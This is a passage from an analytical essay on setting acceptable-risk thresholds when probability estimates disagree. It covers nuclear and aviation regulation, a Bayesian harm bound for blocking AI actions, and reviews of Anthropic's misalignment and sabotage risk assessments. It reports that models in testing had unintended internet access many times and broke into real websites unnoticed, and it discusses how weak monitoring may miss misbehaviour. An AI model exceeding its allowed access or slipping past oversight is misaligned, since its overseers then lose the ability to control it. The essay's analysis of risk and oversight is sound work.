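A limit of 1 in 10,000 makes economic sense if a catastrophe would cost 10,000 times as much as a year of operation is worth. For example, the plant might bring benefits of $10 million a year, and a catastrophe might cost $100 billion, including a monetary value for lost lives.

| Yearly probability | Expected loss | Expected value of a permit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | +$9 million |
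| 1 in 20,000 | $5 million | +$5 million |
| 1 in 500 | $200 million | −$190 million |

Refusing a safe plant gives up $5 million to $9 million a year, while permitting the dangerous one costs an expected $190 million. The regulator can therefore refuse even if the pessimists are probably wrong.

With larger benefits, the same estimates can justify a permit. If the plant is worth $150 million a year, perhaps because it replaces coal power that kills people through air pollution, the break-even probability rises to about 1 in 670. The average estimate of 1 in 1,460 is well below that, so refusing would forgo an expected $81 million a year. A regulator who looks only at the worst estimate, 1 in 500, would still refuse, because at that probability the permit has an expected loss of $50 million a year. A regulator who compares the worst possible mistakes would grant it, because wrongly refusing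 could cost $149 million a year, compared with $50 million for wrongly granting.

Koessler and colleagues separate the estimate of a risk from the limit on how much risk is acceptable. The estimate usually covers only harm, and people weigh the benefits when they set the limit. Someone who thinks a technology is very valuable should argue for a higher limit rather than lower the estimate.

### Probability and confidence

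Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, American officials' estimates of the chance that he was there ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%, and President Obama complained that the discussion was confusing and even misleading. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that analysts can always condense such a range into a single probability, which is clearer and logically equivalent. A statement of confidence is most useful when it instead tells the decision-maker how much the probability might change as new information arrives.

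The three teams' average shows why both matter. Suppose that at another plant everyone agrees on 1 in 1,460 after decades of study. The credence is the same at both plants, so a regulator who must decide today should treat them alike. But a regulator who can wait should investigate only the disputed plant. If an inquiry could establish which team was right, the regulator would permit the $10 million plant in two cases out of three and refuse it in the third. That would be worth $4.7 million a year on average, while refusing now would be worth nothing. At the undisputed plant, another inquiry would be very unlikely to change the decision.

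Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, divide confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and the responsiveness of the estimate to new information. In an experiment with national security professionals, each had a distinct effect on how they evaluated high-stakes decisions. In a second experiment, inexperienced forecasters could consistently tell the three apart. A regulator could therefore reasonably ask assessors to report them separately.

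Combining a range of estimates into one average is harder to defend when nobody can justify the weights. The verdict on the three estimates changes when the pessimists' weight crosses 3.6%, and few people could explain why they deserve 3% instead of 5%. If the average already includes the chance that the pessimists are right, adding a safety margin because the teams disagree counts the same doubt against the plant twice.

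### Bounding harm over plausible theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a safeguard that would block an AI system's action if the probability of harm might be too high. The safeguard holds many theories about the world, gives each a starting weight and updates the weights as data arrive. An average of the theories' estimates can be dangerously low if the true theory has little weight. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory, whichever it is, rather than rely on an average or a single estimate.

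Their proof uses the fact that data rarely count heavily against the truth. For any small δ, the probability that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. With δ at 5%, there is at most a 1 in 20 chance that the weight ever falls below a twentieth of where it started. Let w* be the true theory's starting weight, wᵢ the current weight of theory i, and hᵢ the probability of harm under it. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action,

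true probability of harm ≤ the highest value of wᵢhᵢ / (δw*) over all theories i

If we treat the three teams' estimates as theories with equal starting weights, the initial bound is (1/3 × 1/500) / (0.05 × 1/3), or 4%, which is twenty times the pessimists' own estimate.

A tighter version keeps every theory whose weight is above a cut-off and uses the highest probability of harm that any of them gives. If the cut-off is below δw*, the true theory stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ, and the bound holds while it is there. Here the cut-off is just under 1.7%. The bound stays at 1 in 500 until the pessimistic theory's weight falls below the cut-off, which takes about 1,700 years without a catastrophe. The bound then falls to 1 in 20,000 and the plant passes. The plant would have passed about 400 years earlier if the average were used instead. With δ at 1 in 10,000, the wait would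 be about 4,900 years.

The guarantee holds only if one of the theories is true and someone knows a lower limit on its starting weight, and both conditions are demanding. With a million equally weighted theories and δ at 5%, the cut-off is 1 in 20 million, and some theory with a weight above that will probably predict disaster from almost any action. Adding theories makes the safeguard less likely to miss the true one, but may lead it to block every action.

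The bound's result therefore depends on which possibilities the analyst takes seriously, a weakness it shares with other cautious methods. Its advantage is that a dangerous theory counts until the evidence is strongly against it, even if most people find the theory unlikely.

### How aviation and nuclear regulators use numbers

The aviation limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour applies to each kind of failure that could destroy an aircraft. Regulators derived it from accident statistics, which showed that serious accidents happened about once in a million flight-hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They wanted new designs to do no worse, so they limited the combined probability of all such faults to 1 in 10 million per flight-hour. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 kinds of potentially catastrophic failure and divided this limit equally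 among them.

Since test flights can't demonstrate that figure, manufacturers submit fault trees, failure rates for parts and analyses of shared causes of failure. The rules also forbid designs in which any single failure could be catastrophic, however improbable it seems. For software, regulators require stricter development and testing where an error would be more serious, rather than relying on a failure probability. Once the aircraft is in service, airlines report faults, and regulators can order changes if a part fails more often than expected.

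British nuclear regulators set an upper level of 1 in 10,000 and a lower objective of 1 in a million for the yearly risk that an accident kills a person living near a plant. When the risk is between these levels, the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of any further measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This makes small errors in the estimate less important. An operator whose estimate drops from 1.1 to 0.9 in 10,000 still has to look for improvements, whereas under a single limit of 1 in 10,000 the same drop would change the decision from refusal to approval.

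American reactor licences depend mainly on whether a design can withstand a specified set of accidents, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's figure for core melts is only a benchmark. Aviation and nuclear regulators check designs directly as well as asking for an estimate, so they have some protection if the estimate is badly wrong.

### AI thresholds without probabilities

At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The commitments let them define the thresholds by a model's capabilities or by estimates of risk, among other things. Most companies have chosen capabilities. For example, a company might set a threshold at the ability to help a novice build a known biological weapon, without estimating how likely anyone is to use the model that way.

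Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those thresholds. Testing what a model can do is easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But the risk also depends on who uses the model and which safeguards work, and Koessler and colleagues find it unclear whether capability thresholds keep risk at an acceptable level.

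Anthropic's policy shows how much discretion a company can keep. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz relays the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the policy's third version dropped unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

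Anthropic now publishes regular risk assessments. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) grades its claims in words such as "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". One section covers misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts on aims its developers or the public would reject. It breaks the risk into the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

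Verbal estimates make such a calculation hard to check. Suppose all three factors were probabilities and each was described as "low". If "low" means 10%, their product is 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit for the plant. If it means 1%, the product is 1 in a million.

Anthropic's detailed claims implied that the covered risk was "very low", but the company raised its overall rating to "low" because of increased uncertainty. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz agrees with this change. It is reasonable if the "very low" rating left out the chance that the argument was flawed.

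### A review of one estimate

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

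They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. In Ord and colleagues' terms, they doubted the argument but thought a catastrophe unlikely even if the argument was flawed. This position is coherent, and it separates the probability from the confidence behind it. But the estimate may not apply to later models. If a model is safe mostly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the next one needs a new assessment.

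The dispute is partly about what the absence of alarming evidence shows. Anthropic argues that it would probably have noticed dangerous behaviour. If its monitoring would catch such behaviour 90% of the time, finding nothing multiplies the odds of safety by ten, but if it would catch only half, the odds merely double. Mowshowitz points out that in one set of tests Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and the company didn't notice until a later review, although the models had broken into real websites. Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples, not in the public report, that made them think the monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

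The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed parts, but removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions during the company's checks.

Other reviews have agreed with Anthropic's conclusion while criticizing its reasons. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, partly because people had used it for weeks without a serious incident. If each week counts as one trial, six such weeks rule out only weekly probabilities above about 39%, so this evidence mainly helps rule out dangers that would appear quickly and often. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported a "very low" rating for the risk from AI that automates research.

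In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that this risk was low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because models should cross a warning threshold before the risk becomes high. A rule based on capabilities could therefore have required different actions from a rule based on risk on the same day.

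### Who should make the estimate

An operator can get a misleadingly low estimate from honest assessors by consulting several and choosing among their answers. Suppose the true yearly probability is 1 in 2,000, and assessors' estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. About 24% of the estimates will fall below a threshold of 1 in 10,000. An operator who privately asks five independent assessors and submits the lowest estimate has a 75% chance of passing. The regulator can prevent this by choosing the assessor or by requiring operators to disclose every estimate they commission.

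Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, and announces that a METR team will get access similar to an employee's. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives them, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

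Even when evaluators have access to a developer's evidence, others may still be unable to check their judgment. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. Readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust, but no evaluator has a record of resolved catastrophe estimates to justify that trust.

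In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the company. Cotra has worked on METR's investigations and thinks companies' current safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify. Outsiders also have different incentives from employees, because a catastrophe would harm them but they gain less from faster development.

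Even an independent official may prefer high estimates, because they may expect blame for a disaster but not for the benefits lost when a plant never opens. It therefore helps if one body estimates the risk and another, which is also accountable for lost benefits, decides how much risk to accept.

### Sincere optimists and the law

The Model Penal Code, adopted by the American Law Institute in 1962 as a template for state criminal laws, defines a reckless person as one who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The disregard must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. The Code sets no probability for "substantial". Whether a risk is unjustifiable depends partly on the activity's purpose, so a surgeon may justifiably take a risk of death that would be reckless in a prank.

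Suppose the evidence supports a yearly probability of 1 in 500. An operator who accepts that figure and runs the plant for $10 million a year is plausibly reckless. An operator who sincerely believes the figure is 1 in 100,000 probably isn't, because they aren't conscious of the larger risk. They may still be negligent, which under the Code means that they should have been aware of that risk and that their failure to be aware of it was a gross deviation from reasonable care. Of the three readings of risk, the one based on the actor's beliefs therefore matters most for recklessness, and the one based on the evidence matters most for negligence.

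Under the Code, recklessly causing a death is manslaughter, while negligently causing one is a lesser offence. Recklessly putting someone in danger of death is a crime even if nobody is hurt, but the Code has no general equivalent for negligence. A sincere optimist whose plant happens not to fail would therefore usually be guilty of neither homicide nor endangerment.

A calibration record could change this. An operator who knows their past forecasts of equipment failures were too low has reason to think their other estimates are also too low. Continuing to rely on those estimates without checking them starts to look like conscious disregard. An operator who has never seen such a record has a better defence, unless they avoided compiling one because they suspected it would show their forecasts were too low.

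Many countries make nuclear operators pay for accident damage without proof of fault, even if the operators sincerely believed the risk was low. But payment comes after the accident, and a large enough catastrophe would cost more than any operator owns. A regulator can act earlier by making operators compile and read their forecasting records before they receive a permit.
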